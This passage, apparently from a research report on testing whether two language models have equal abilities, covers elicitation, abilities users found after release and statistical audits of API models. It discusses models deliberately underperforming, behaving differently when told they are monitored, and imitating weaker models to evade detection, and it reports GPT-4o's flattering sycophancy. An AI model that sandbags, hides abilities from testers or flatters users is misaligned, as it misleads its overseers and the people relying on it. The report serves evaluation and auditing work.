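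Matching users also requires a forecast, because the same $1,000 buys more attempts as tokens get cheaper, and people share successful prompts and scaffolds. A developer who relies on this rule has to say how long the match should last and repeat the tests when that period ends.

### Models that underperform on purpose

More tokens and better scaffolds help only if the model uses them to do its best. A model might score below its ability because of its training or instructions, or because it responds differently when it detects a test. If B scores below its ability and A doesn't, the two could tie even though B is more capable.

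Testers have a few ways to look for deliberate underperformance. METR checked whether GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's results fitted earlier trends and other benchmarks, and read the model's written reasoning. METR found no sign that the model was underperforming deliberately, but described this evidence as weak. Among other assurances, OpenAI said it had not directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning.

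Mahran also discusses adding random noise to models' parameters, a method that Tice and colleagues (2025) tested. Noise normally makes a model worse, but models that were underperforming on purpose often got better, probably because the noise disrupted the underperformance before it did much damage to the underlying skill. When models were instructed to do badly, noise improved scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. There is less evidence for models without such instructions. Noise also raised the score of one model that was told to do its best but came across a reason to do badly. That model also returned to full performance when the researchers removed a statement from its prompt saying that its answers were being monitored.

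Test awareness can affect a comparison even without deliberate concealment, since a model might respond more cautiously when a prompt looks like an exam. Santos-Grueiro's bound is of little use here, because long tests of dangerous skills rarely look like ordinary use. The risk in comparing A and B is greatest if their training differed in ways that could change how they respond to tests, such as new training on tasks that resemble evaluations.

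### What a grader cannot tell apart

Mahran's single-author preprint from October 2026 focuses on the limits of the grader, starting from the idea that nobody can judge a difference they can't perceive. Mahran groups together all the inputs that an agent, whether a person or a model, can't tell apart, and calls this grouping the agent's partition. One partition refines another if each of its groups fits inside one of the other's groups. The theory assumes that an agent's reply depends only on the group the input falls into.

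Suppose an examiner can tell red wine from white but can't tell one grape from another. In what Mahran calls an echo test, she pours a glass, and a taster has to pour back one that she can't distinguish from it. A taster who can tell red from white can pass every time. One who also recognises grapes can pass by ignoring that extra knowledge. A taster who can't tell red from white must give the same reply to both, and one of those replies will be wrong. Once the examiner has tried every wine, a pass shows that the taster can make at least the distinctions the examiner can, but not whether the taster can make any others.

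Mahran proves that a test the examiner can grade establishes only that a taster can draw the examiner's own distinctions. If models A and B both pass, the developer knows that each can draw at least the grader's distinctions, but B might still draw some that A can't. Eliciting the models harder does not remove this limit on what a test can show. A sharper grader can raise it, and so can several graders who notice different things. For example, an examiner who can only tell red from white and another who can only tell sweet from dry can together separate four kinds of wine, but a second examiner who also sees only colour adds nothing.

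The examiner could also use labelled bottles, which let her check answers about grapes that she can't taste herself. Reference answers and programs that run a model's code allow the same kind of check on language models. A correct answer shows that the taster can recognise the grape, but a wrong answer doesn't show that he can't, because he may be pretending. Mahran proves that if a model imitates a weaker one exactly, no test of its behaviour can distinguish the two. A developer who infers from tests alone that B lacks an ability must therefore assume that B was cooperating.

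The theorem about exact imitation follows almost directly from its premise, much like Santos-Grueiro's result, and does not show how likely real models are to imitate weaker ones so well. The conclusion about passing also assumes that the examiner tries every possible input, which nobody can do with a language model. The lower limit is also of little use for judging skill. A model that can repeat its prompt word for word can tell all prompts apart, so it passes the echo test even if it cannot answer any of the prompts. Mahran acknowledges this and treats telling inputs apart as necessary for a skill, but not sufficient.

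Mahran predicts that eliciting a model harder will not make this kind of concealment easier to detect, while improving the grader can. The prediction rests partly on the assumption that a larger elicitation budget only adds distinctions. Mahran admits that this isn't always true in practice, because a new prompt can also suppress an ability. The prediction also doesn't apply where elicitation breaks the concealment, and nobody appears to have tested it yet.

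The limit on detecting exact imitation applies to tests that leave the model unchanged. Fine-tuning and adding noise both change the model, so they can reveal capabilities that no prompt would. A developer who has already tried many prompts on A and B will therefore probably learn more by fine-tuning both on a few good examples than by trying many more prompts.

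## Abilities that users found after release

Users have several times got a model to do things that its developer had not reported, sometimes within a day of release and sometimes after more than a month. Users far outnumber the developer's testers, bring problems that no tester thought of, and keep using the model after the developer has stopped testing it. A few spend weeks on a single task.

Earlier testing missed some of these abilities because no test called for them, and missed others because testers tried the task with the wrong prompt, without a scaffold, or too few times.

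### The wrong prompt

OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside users in June 2020. The company had reported that the model failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication. By July, some early users had found a way around this, including players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that ran on GPT-3. They wrote a fictional dialogue in which a character solved the problem one step at a time, and GPT-3 could then get the right answer. Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue* traces how others, including several academic groups, later rediscovered the technique under names such as "scratchpad" and "chain-of-thought". A Google team led by Jason Wei published its paper on the method in January 2022, according to Virtual Uncle's *4chan Figured Out AI Reasoning Two Years Before Google’s Research Team Did*. That was about 18 months after the first users had found it.

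Gwern explains the improvement by how mistakes compound. If a calculation has five steps and one mistake spoils the answer, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds 59% of the time, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time succeeds 95% of the time. Writing out the steps makes each one easier, so a modest gain per step becomes a large gain overall. At the time, the technique seemed to help only models with more than about 80 billion parameters, probably because smaller ones made too many mistakes at each step. A small model and a large one could therefore both fail at multiplication and look equivalent, but perform very differently once someone got them to write out the steps.

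The LessWrong post *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* describes how an early user got GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. One copy of the model returned the first number on the list, another kept a running total, and the user in effect acted as a scaffold by carrying the results between them. GPT-3 still struggled with large additions, and in the full run the user twice had to discard a useless reply and ask again.

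Chess gives a clearer comparison between models. Grant Slatton, a software engineer, had expected GPT-4 to play at about 1000 Elo, but even with long prompts, board descriptions and step-by-step reasoning, it lost badly to a chess program that looked only one move ahead. On 18 September 2023, Slatton (2023) reported that a new OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, played at around 1800. It easily beat the chess program Stockfish at a level rated 1700, lost respectably at the next level, rated 2000, and never tried an illegal move. Carlini, a security researcher who plays casually, then put the model on the chess site Lichess for anyone to challenge. The model could beat Carlini but lost to one of his co-workers.

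GPT-4 was the more capable model in general, so a developer who relied on general benchmarks would have expected it to play chess better than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Slatton concluded that the problem was the chat models, which OpenAI had trained further on people's ratings to make them good at conversation. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct instead continues a given text. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, pointed to a note in which OpenAI said that GPT-4's pre-training data contained chess games written as lists of moves, all between players rated 1800 or higher. A model that continues text can treat a game as one of these lists and add the next move, but a chat prompt looks quite different from those lists.

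Better prompts recovered some of the chess ability in chat models. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* estimated that ChatGPT played at around 1000 Elo with the right prompt. Its author later added that the post understated the ability, because gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct reached 1800 to 2000. A player rated 800 points above an opponent should score about 99%. The estimates came from games against different opponents, so the true gap may be smaller, but it is far larger than most gaps between related models on general benchmarks. In experiments that Willison described, a model played much better when it was shown three examples of correct replies, and also when it had to repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one.

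Other developers' models did not help predict this. More than a year after Slatton's report, Willison wrote that only OpenAI models had shown a talent for chess.

### Abilities that the tests left out

OpenAI tested whether GPT-4V could tell where a photograph was taken. The *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (OpenAI, 2023) reports that the model could generally name the city at best, which made it less useful for finding someone's exact location. When OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, the image sections of its system card (OpenAI, 2025) covered sexual and self-harm content, identifying people, and unjustified guesses about them, but did not discuss identifying places.

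Users discovered almost at once that OpenAI's new models could guess where a photo was taken. BGR's *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (2025), dated the day after the release, described a viral trend of people asking the models to locate their pictures. Earlier models could do this less precisely, according to heise's *ChatGPT can now localize image locations much more precisely*. The new ones examined parts of an image more closely and used what they found to search the web. OpenAI's announcement had described this kind of image reasoning without mentioning locations, but the company may have known about the ability. Its statement, reprinted in PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025), listed finding locations in emergencies among the models' uses.

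The ability became famous later that month, when the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that o3 had named the exact beach in a photo that showed little but sand, sky and water. Sceptics suggested that o3 had read hidden location data in the file or remembered earlier conversations. Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* ruled out most of these explanations by using the blogger's unpublished photos, flipped left to right and saved as new screenshots to remove hidden data. o3 placed a photo of rocks and a home-made flag within 8 km of the correct spot in Nepal.

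Around the same time, o3 narrowly beat Sam Patterson, a highly ranked player, over five rounds of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where street photos were taken. Willison (2025) reported that Patterson had also put false coordinates in the image files, and that o3 noticed they didn't match the scenery.

The largest of these tests came a year after the release. In *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work*, Goedecke gave 200 photos from public collections to o3, with a plain request to think carefully about the location. Half of its guesses were within 83 km, and 58 of the 200 were within 25 km. o3 may have seen some of these photos in training, but Goedecke argued that it would have done better if it had.

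Newer OpenAI models did worse than o3 on the same photos. GPT-5.4 had a median error of 163 km and placed 26 photos within 25 km of the correct location, while GPT-5.5 had a median error of 157 km and placed 39 within 25 km. Chance is very unlikely to explain the drop from o3's 58 photos to GPT-5.4's 26, but it is less certain that GPT-5.5 is worse than o3 at this range. Goedecke tried only one prompt on the newer models, so another prompt might narrow the gap.

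Bellingcat, a group of investigative journalists, had noticed a similar loss much earlier, when GPT-5 came out. It tested 24 models on its staff's holiday photos and graded each answer from 0 to 10. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* calls GPT-5 a "considerable downgrade" from o4-mini-high, a smaller model that OpenAI had released together with o3. GPT-5 in its "Thinking" mode named the wrong country for a city street that the older model had identified correctly. The test used only about 20 photos, but Goedecke's results for later models are consistent with it. An evaluation suite without photo locations would not have shown this loss. Researchers who relied on o4-mini-high couldn't go back to it, because OpenAI had removed the option of choosing it.

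Users had found smaller surprises of this kind in GPT-3. Gwern records that one early user, Sharif Shameem, found that it could write JSX, a language for building web pages, from a plain description of the page. Another, Harley Turan, found that it could match emoji with plausible colour codes.

### Too few attempts

OpenAI judged that o3 fell below its "High" threshold for hacking. Pattern Labs, a security company that tested the model before release, found that it solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The model's average success rate at finding and exploiting software flaws was 29%. Pattern Labs concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

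Five weeks later, *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899, a remote zeroday vulnerability* (Heelan, 2025) reported that o3 had found a previously unknown flaw in the Linux kernel. Heelan used the model without a scaffold or tools. The flaw was in ksmbd, the part of the kernel that shares files over a network. When one connection logs off, the kernel frees memory that another connection may still be using. To spot this, o3 had to work out how the two connections could interfere with each other. Heelan wrote that he knew of no earlier public report of a language model finding a flaw of that kind (quoted in Willison, 2025). Linuxiac's *ChatGPT’s o3 Model Found Remote Zeroday in Linux Kernel Code* (2025) reported that developers had already released a fix, which is strong evidence that the flaw was real.

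Heelan had relied on many attempts. He first ran o3 100 times on code containing a flaw he had chosen as a benchmark. According to his post, which drspod quotes in an online forum, o3 found the flaw in 8 runs, reported no flaw in 66, and raised a false alarm in 28. These add up to 102, so at least one figure must be slightly off. At a success rate of 8%, a tester would need 36 runs to have a 95% chance of finding the flaw.

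More than three quarters of o3's reports were false alarms, so Heelan also needed to know which ones were worth pursuing. He had been auditing ksmbd himself and knew it well, and he chose which code to show the model. A less experienced user might have given up after a few false reports. This complicates the comparison with Pattern Labs' estimate, which was for a moderately skilled attacker.

No one could have predicted from scores on the hacking challenges which models could do this. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 34% on finding and exploiting flaws, slightly better than o3, and solved 9 of the 13 medium challenges. A developer might reasonably have treated the two as equivalent on that evidence, but could not have known from it how often o4-mini would find the flaw in Heelan's benchmark.

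### Changes that users noticed and tests missed

Users sometimes notice a change without looking for one. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had made the model noticeably more sycophantic, flattering users, confirming their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive decisions. The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

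OpenAI had run automated tests and an A/B test, which gives the new version to some users and compares their responses with everyone else's. The results seemed to favour the release. Some testers had doubts after talking to the model, but the company overruled them on the basis of the test results, a decision that Willison (2025) called its biggest mistake. OpenAI also trained the update on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people may well approve of a reply that flatters them. If so, an A/B test that measures approval would also fail to show that flattery is a problem.

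OpenAI found that ChatGPT's memory of a user's earlier conversations sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that this was widespread. An evaluation suite that starts every item with an empty conversation can't detect that effect. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company promised more tests and more chances for users to try a model before release.

This was a change in what the model tended to do rather than a new ability, and nobody needed special prompts to see it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, so a very large number of people encountered the tendency in ordinary conversation within hours. Users are much less likely to notice an ability that appears only when someone knows what to ask for.

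A model's replies can also change while its parameters stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run Claude, which made some of its replies worse between August and early September 2025. According to Willison's (2025) summary of the company's status notes, one bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and became more common from 29 August.

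Users began to complain in early August. Anthropic wrote that its evaluations "simply didn't capture the degradation users were reporting", partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Willison also quotes Anthropic's explanation that privacy rules limited its engineers' access to conversations, which made it harder to find the replies users were complaining about.

An average score can hide a software fault. Suppose a bug affects 2% of requests and halves the chance of a correct answer on those. A model that normally scores 70% would then score 69.3%, a drop well within the smallest equivalence margin that a 1,000-item test can support. If users send a million requests a day, the bug would still affect 20,000 of them. Even if a developer has shown that models A and B are equivalent, running B on faulty software could make them perform differently, so any claim about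 what users will experience has to cover the software as well as the model.

### How long discovery took

The table gives the time from each release to the earliest public report discussed here. Someone may have found the ability earlier without reporting it, so the real delays may be shorter.

| Ability or change | Start | First report | Delay | Main reason that testing missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
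| Step-by-step arithmetic in GPT-3 | June 2020 | July 2020 | About a month | Wrong prompt |
| Adding up a list with several copies of GPT-3 | June 2020 | Not clear | Not clear | No scaffold |
| Chess in gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | September 2023 | 18 September 2023 | About a day | Earlier tests used chat models and other prompts |
| Locating photos with o3 | 16 April 2025 | 17 April 2025 | 1 day | No test in the published results |
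| Kernel flaw found with o3 | 16 April 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 36 days | Too few attempts, and no test on real code of this kind |
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 25 April 2025 | By 28 April 2025 | 3 days at most | Tests and A/B results seemed good |
| Serving faults in Claude | 5 August 2025 | Early August 2025 | Days | Few requests affected, and Claude often recovered |

Testers can miss an ability for more than one reason at once. o3's ability to work out where photos were taken depended partly on tools that could crop images and search the web, so someone testing the model without tools might have missed it even with a suitable test. Finding the kernel flaw took both many attempts and an expert who knew where to look.

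Users quickly found abilities that they could test with one obvious question and whose results they could easily check. For example, someone who asks a model where their holiday photo was taken already knows the answer, and anyone who knows the rules of chess can see whether a move is legal. But checking a report of a kernel flaw takes a specialist. Users probably take longest to find abilities that need both an unusual method and an expert to judge the results, and these include many of the dangerous ones.

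After users first report an ability, word of it can take a long time to spread, and checking the report can take just as long. Step-by-step reasoning was common knowledge among GPT-3 enthusiasts long before the January 2022 paper, but a developer who followed only academic work would have tested later models without it. Nobody appears to have tested Piper's claims about her prompt properly until Goedecke did so a year later, although the test took about six hours of work and cost about $15.

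The delays also distort comparisons between A and B. By the time the developer finishes B, thousands of people may have spent a year finding out what A can do, while nobody outside the company has used B. A will therefore have more known abilities even if the two models are identical. A fair comparison would test B with every prompt and method that worked for users of A, using the same number of attempts. This would identify abilities that B shares with A and ones that B has lost, such as working out where a photo was taken, but not abilities that are new in B.

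### Which finds people report

People rarely publish failures, so a collection of successes can make an ability look more reliable than it is. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of locating a certain kind of photo by luck. If 1,000 people each try one photo, about ten will get a surprisingly accurate answer, and those ten are the most likely to post their results. Readers who don't know about the other 990 attempts can't judge how reliable the ability is.

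Astral Codex Ten's test is more useful than most because it included the misses. o3 placed a flat, empty plain on the border of Texas and New Mexico about 110 miles from the right spot. It got a student's room, a patch of lawn and the blogger's old house wrong, and needed four guesses to identify a brown stretch of river. In one set of results from readers, quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On AI Geoguessr*, o3 mistook an amusement park in New Jersey for somewhere in Southern California, 3,800 km away. The blogger concluded that o3 did best on places where tourists take many photos. These include the sites of its two most striking successes, the test's trail in Nepal and Piper's beach.

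The evidence for Piper's prompt is weaker than the evidence for the ability. She had built the prompt over time by asking o3 how it could have avoided each mistake and adding the advice, and she believed it greatly improved the results. In Goedecke's test it had a median error of 102 km, compared with 83 km for the plain request. With 200 photos, that difference could be chance, but the test makes a large improvement very unlikely. o3 was already good at the task, so people who tried the long prompt and got a good answer gave the prompt the credit. Goedecke points out that asking the model whether a change to the prompt was an improvement doesn't help, because it will almost always agree that it was.

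The person writing the prompts can also contribute more to an impressive result than readers notice. A commenter on the LessWrong post about GPT-3 made this point, adding that the examples that spread furthest would be those where the human's help was hardest to see. Another reader tried the same question in AI Dungeon and got a muddled answer. The post's author replied that the reader had probably given up too soon, since the method depended on correcting the model over several turns. If so, the post showed what GPT-3 could do with repeated correction from a person.

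Failures spread when they are funny, and before the end of 2023 many people had watched videos of ChatGPT making absurd illegal chess moves, which helped convince them that language models couldn't play chess. Slatton's careful negative result with GPT-4 supported the same conclusion. The videos and Slatton's result were fair evidence about the chat models with the prompts people had tried, but not about gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, or even about ChatGPT with better prompts.

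The table is also biased toward short delays because it leaves out abilities that nobody has found yet. Suppose model A has ten hidden abilities, and users would find five within a month and the other five only after ten years. After one year, the table would include only the first five, all with delays of a month or less, and a developer might wrongly conclude that users had found every ability.

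## Testing whether two models produce the same distribution of outputs

Users discover an ability only when somebody tries the right task, and an evaluation suite covers only the tasks that somebody included. A developer can also compare models A and B without deciding in advance which abilities matter. The developer gives both models the same prompts, collects many replies from each, and checks whether the two sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same distribution. This method needs no answer key, so it works for essays and conversations as well as exam questions.

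Statisticians call this a two-sample test. Researchers built most of the versions for language models so that customers can check whether a company is running the model it advertises or a cheaper copy. These customers use the model through an API, which lets their software send prompts to the company's servers.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, worked out a method that takes four steps.

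1. The tester chooses a set of prompts that represents the task of interest. The main experiments used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a snippet of Wikipedia in one of five languages.
2. The tester samples 250 replies from each model, an average of ten per prompt, and cuts them off at 50 tokens.
3. The tester calculates a distance between the two sets of replies.
4. The tester works out how often chance alone would produce a distance that large.

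The distance in the third step is the maximum mean discrepancy. It depends on a kernel, a rule that gives any two replies a similarity score. The tester compares only replies to the same prompt and calculates

average similarity of two replies from A + average similarity of two replies from B − 2 × average similarity of one reply from each.

Suppose each reply is "yes" or "no", and two replies have similarity 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. A answers "yes" 90% of the time and B 60%. Two replies from A match with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, two from B with 0.52, and one from each with 0.58. The distance is 0.82 + 0.52 − 2 × 0.58 = 0.18. If both models answered "yes" 90% of the time, the distance would be zero.

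For longer replies, Gao and colleagues got the best results with a kernel that counts the positions where two replies have the same token. If each word is one token, "The cat sat" and "The dog sat" score 2.

Even two samples from the same model will differ a little, so in the fourth step the tester draws two fresh samples from A, calculates the distance between them, and repeats this 1,000 times. If 30 of these distances are at least as large as the one between A and B, the p-value is 0.03, and a tester working at the 5% level concludes that the models differ. A tester who can't draw that many samples can instead pool the replies from both models, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and use the distances between those groups.

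### What the test detected

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on copies of open models, some of which they had quantized and others watermarked. A watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words that lets a provider recognise its own text. The test's median power, the probability of detecting a difference that exists, was 77.4%. The test was much weaker on copies that stored each parameter in 16 bits instead of 32.

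Power also depended heavily on the model. The table gives the share of tests that found a difference for five of the models. The last column compares each model with itself, so it shows the false alarm rate.

| Model | 4-bit copy | 8-bit copy | Watermarked copy | Same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% | 7% |
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
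| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve a particular model. In the summer of 2024, nine companies used these endpoints to serve four of Meta's Llama models. They counted an endpoint as different only if it failed the test against both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's model, and 11 of the 31 did. Some differed greatly. The search company Perplexity's copy of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's version as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

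Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3 8B on 1,000 programming examples, then ran the test with the usual Wikipedia prompts. After one pass through the examples (42 training steps), more than half the time the test detected a change in how the model continued the articles.

### More sensitive tests

A kernel that compares replies position by position can react strongly to trivial differences. One provider's copy of Mistral 7B left out the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every later character by one position. The kernel test rejected this copy every time. After Zhu, Ye and colleagues restored the space, the test rejected it only 21% of the time (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025).

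Their own test takes one reply from the model under test and 100 from the reference model for each of 100 prompts. At each position in a reply, the reference model's probabilities rank every token from most to least likely. A reply's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks, so a reply made of likely tokens gets a low score. The tester then finds where the single reply's score falls among the scores of the 100 reference replies. If the models are the same, it is equally likely to fall anywhere, and over 100 prompts the positions spread evenly. If the model under test tends to choose tokens that are less likely under the reference model, the positions bunch near the top.

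Zhu and colleagues considered a provider that secretly sends some share of requests to a different model, and averaged each test's power over shares from 0 to 100%. When the different model was a 4-bit copy of Gemma-2 9B, their test averaged 0.39 and the kernel test averaged 0.21. Neither test reliably detected 8-bit copies of Gemma or Mistral, for which both averages were below 0.1.

Testers can also remove most of the randomness in sampling by using the same random numbers as the provider. They can then calculate which token the advertised model should have produced at each position. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) found that more than 98% of tokens matched exactly when the provider was honest, and that the test detected a 4-bit copy almost perfectly within 300 tokens.

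The remaining mismatches arise because computers round numbers slightly differently depending on the chip and on how many requests they are processing at once. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen model, always choosing its most likely token, gave 80 different replies to the same prompt in 1,000 runs. A test of whether two set-ups run the same model therefore has to tolerate some difference. They set this tolerance, or equivalence margin, by pooling results from set-ups they had decided to accept, such as different chips. For one model, a widely used software library differed from the others about as much as a deliberately degraded set-up did, and they left it out of the pool. Choosing the margin therefore took judgement as well as statistics.

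*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that compares token probabilities instead of text. About 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, report the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The tester sends the letter "x", asks for one token in return, and repeats this ten times for each version. A change in the average log-probabilities suggests that the model has changed.

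Both tests were tried on 290 altered copies of five small open models. Accuracy was the probability that a test ranks a changed copy as more suspicious than an unchanged one, where 0.5 is guessing. It was 0.915 for the one-letter test and 0.670 for the kernel test with 10 samples per prompt. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking a model every hour for a year would cost $0.14 with the one-letter test and $146 with the kernel test. The one-letter test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning.

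Most endpoints don't report probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) detect changes without them by finding prompts on which two tokens are tied for most likely. A model gives each token a score, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(score/T), where T is the temperature setting. Suppose a small change to the model puts one of the tied tokens ahead by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's share of the pair rises from 50% to 50.25%, which would take hundreds of thousands of samples to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, the odds in its favor become about 22,000 to 1, so the other token almost never appears and a few samples are enough to notice the change.

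Where one token has a clear lead, the same change has no visible effect at low temperature. The tester therefore has to find prompts where the top tokens are tied. To do this, the tester sends very short prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that get more than one answer. Chauvin and colleagues found at least one such prompt for 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In controlled experiments, the accuracy of detecting a single step of fine-tuning was 0.87 on the same scale as before.

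### Why no test can cover every difference

Suppose model A gives each of n possible replies with equal probability, while model B gives only half of them, chosen at random, each twice as often. The models are very different, with a total variation distance of 0.5. But as long as no reply repeats, a sample from B looks like a sample from A, because both are random lists of distinct replies. Repeats become likely only after roughly √n samples, for the same reason that a group of only 23 people has an even chance of including two who share a birthday.

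A test that works for arbitrary distributions over n outcomes needs a number of samples that grows at least as fast as √n. If the tester knows neither distribution in advance, the number grows faster, roughly as n^(2/3).

With Llama-3's vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, there are about 10²⁵⁵ possible 50-token replies, and the square root of that number is more than 10¹²⁷. Even if only four tokens were plausible at each position, there would be about 10³⁰ plausible replies, and the square root would be about 10¹⁵.

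Gao and colleagues used 250 samples. Their test works because the kernel compares only which token is at each position, and quantization, watermarks and fine-tuning usually change which tokens appear there. They also tried kernels that would detect any difference given enough samples, such as one that counts only identical replies. A small sample may contain no identical replies, and the measured distance is then zero however different the models are.

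A tester could also avoid the bound by assuming that the output distributions have a simple structure. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) proposes approximating a language model by a weighted automaton, a machine with a finite number of states whose weighted steps determine the probability of every text. Testers could then use statistical methods for such machines to check whether two distributions agree within a tolerance.

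The proposal is far from practical. It covers only single-layer networks, while commercial models have dozens of layers. The conversion also requires running the network on every text formed by joining a beginning and an ending, each up to a chosen length. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a maximum length of two tokens, that is about 10²⁰ texts. The first step of the proof also has a gap, because the intermediate machine needs information about a text's last token before it reads the first token.

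The √n bound applies to people who see only replies. A developer who has both models can calculate the exact probability of any reply under each, which makes the problem much easier. The developer samples replies from A and, for each one, records the fraction by which B's probability is lower than A's, or 0 if it is not lower. For example, if A gives a reply with probability 0.020 and B with probability 0.015, the developer records 0.25. The average of these records estimates the total variation distance between A and B. Because each record is between 0 and 1, 10,000 replies are enough to estimate the distance to within about one percentage point, however many replies are possible.

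A developer can use this kind of test to check the first premise of the coverage argument, that A and B give the same answers on the prompts in the suite, but not the premises about other prompts.

### What passing the test leaves open

If B passes a two-sample test, the tester has found no significant difference from A. There are several reasons not to conclude from this that the models are fully equivalent, even though the test compares whole distributions instead of scores.

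The result covers only the prompts in the test. Zhu and colleagues state their hypothesis for every possible prompt, but each test uses 100. If 1 prompt in 10,000 contains a string that makes B reply in French, there is a 99% chance that none of the 100 contains it.

The test may also miss a difference on the prompts it does include. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that a provider has swapped Llama-3.1 8B for an 8-bit copy, and runs the kernel test. The copy would pass 92% of the time and the original 95%, so after a pass the customer should still put the chance of a swap at 49%. For a difference that the test detects 77.4% of the time, a pass would lower the chance to about 19%. Before relying on a pass, a tester has to measure how often the test detects the kind of difference that matters, much as software testers plant faults in a program to check a test suite.

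More samples don't help if the kernel can't detect the difference between the models. Gao and colleagues prove that the distance computed with their kernel depends only on how often each token appears at each position, and not on which tokens appear together. Suppose a user asks for a capital city and its country. Model A answers "Paris, France" half the time and "Rome, Italy" half the time. Model B gives four answers equally often: "Paris, France", "Rome, Italy", "Paris, Italy" and "Rome, France". Half of B's answers are wrong, but the distance is exactly zero because each city and each country appears in half of both models' answers.

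Rare behaviour is also very hard to detect. If B replies as A does 99% of the time and gives a very different kind of reply the other 1%, the maximum mean discrepancy between A and B is 0.01², or one ten-thousandth, of the distance between the two kinds of reply. The bugs that made some of Claude's replies worse in 2025 affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, according to Chauvin and colleagues. If they affected requests at random, the discrepancy from normal service would have been about 2.6% of the distance between faulty and sound replies. An ability that B shows once in 10,000 replies would make no measurable difference.

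These tests also don't include stronger elicitation. A tester could add a scaffold's prompts to the test set, but the experiments here used Wikipedia passages, ordinary chats, programming and maths questions, and single letters or tokens. No set of prompts can replace fine-tuning, as the example of the spare block of parameters showed.

### Every new version fails

A developer comparing A with a real successor B will rarely see a pass. B is A with further training, and if the one-letter test can detect a single step of fine-tuning, a sensitive test will reject almost any B after thousands of steps. The developer already knew that the models were different. It would be more useful to know which abilities had changed, but the test doesn't show this.

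Chauvin and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new model from a change in the software or chips that run it. They monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. When they asked four providers about changes they had suspected earlier, two did not answer and two declined to give details, so nobody outside those companies knows whether those changes affected what the models could do. In their later study of tied tokens, they saw lasting changes on 8 of 53 endpoints over 23 days. A public notice explained one of these changes: the provider had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different model.

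The size of the distance is only a rough guide to changes in ability. Gao and colleagues found that the distance between copies of the Llama models accounted for 39% of the variation in the differences between their scores on a set of programming problems. Some pairs were far apart in distribution but had nearly the same score, because both copies got nearly everything wrong in different ways. For instance, one wrote faulty code and the other wrote nonsense.

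A claim that a new version is equivalent to the old one has to allow for some difference, for example by stating that the total variation distance between their output distributions is below a margin. This is harder to establish from replies alone than a difference is. For arbitrary distributions over n possible outputs, the number of samples needed to tell a small distance from a larger one grows almost as fast as n, rather than as √n.

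A developer with both models can measure the distance directly, but choosing the margin is hard. Small differences accumulate over a long reply. If A's and B's probabilities for the next token differ by a total variation distance of 0.01 at every step, the distance between whole replies can reach about 0.39 after 50 tokens and 0.99 after 500. Two models that seem the same to any reader could therefore fail a test with any sensible margin on long replies. Even on short replies, a small margin can allow a dangerous change. If B gives a harmful reply 5% of the time where A never does, the distance on that prompt can be as low as 0.05, but a user who asks 100 times is almost certain to get a harmful reply at least once.

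These tests are more useful when the developer claims that nothing has changed. If a company moves A to new chips, or a customer wants to know whether today's A is the one that passed its safety assessment, a rejection is evidence that something has changed. The customer can then run more expensive tests of particular abilities.

### Traces of training on other tasks

Gao and colleagues found that training on code changed a model's Wikipedia continuations, which may allow a stronger argument. If any further training, on any subject and however little, left a detectable trace on every prompt, a tester wouldn't need to guess which ability B might have gained. Passing on a few arbitrary prompts would be strong evidence that B was a copy of A with no further training. Such a copy has all of A's abilities, including the latent ones, so a small test would support a claim of equal abilities. The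 one-letter test is consistent with this idea, because the letter "x" is unrelated to the conversations that Chauvin and colleagues used for training.

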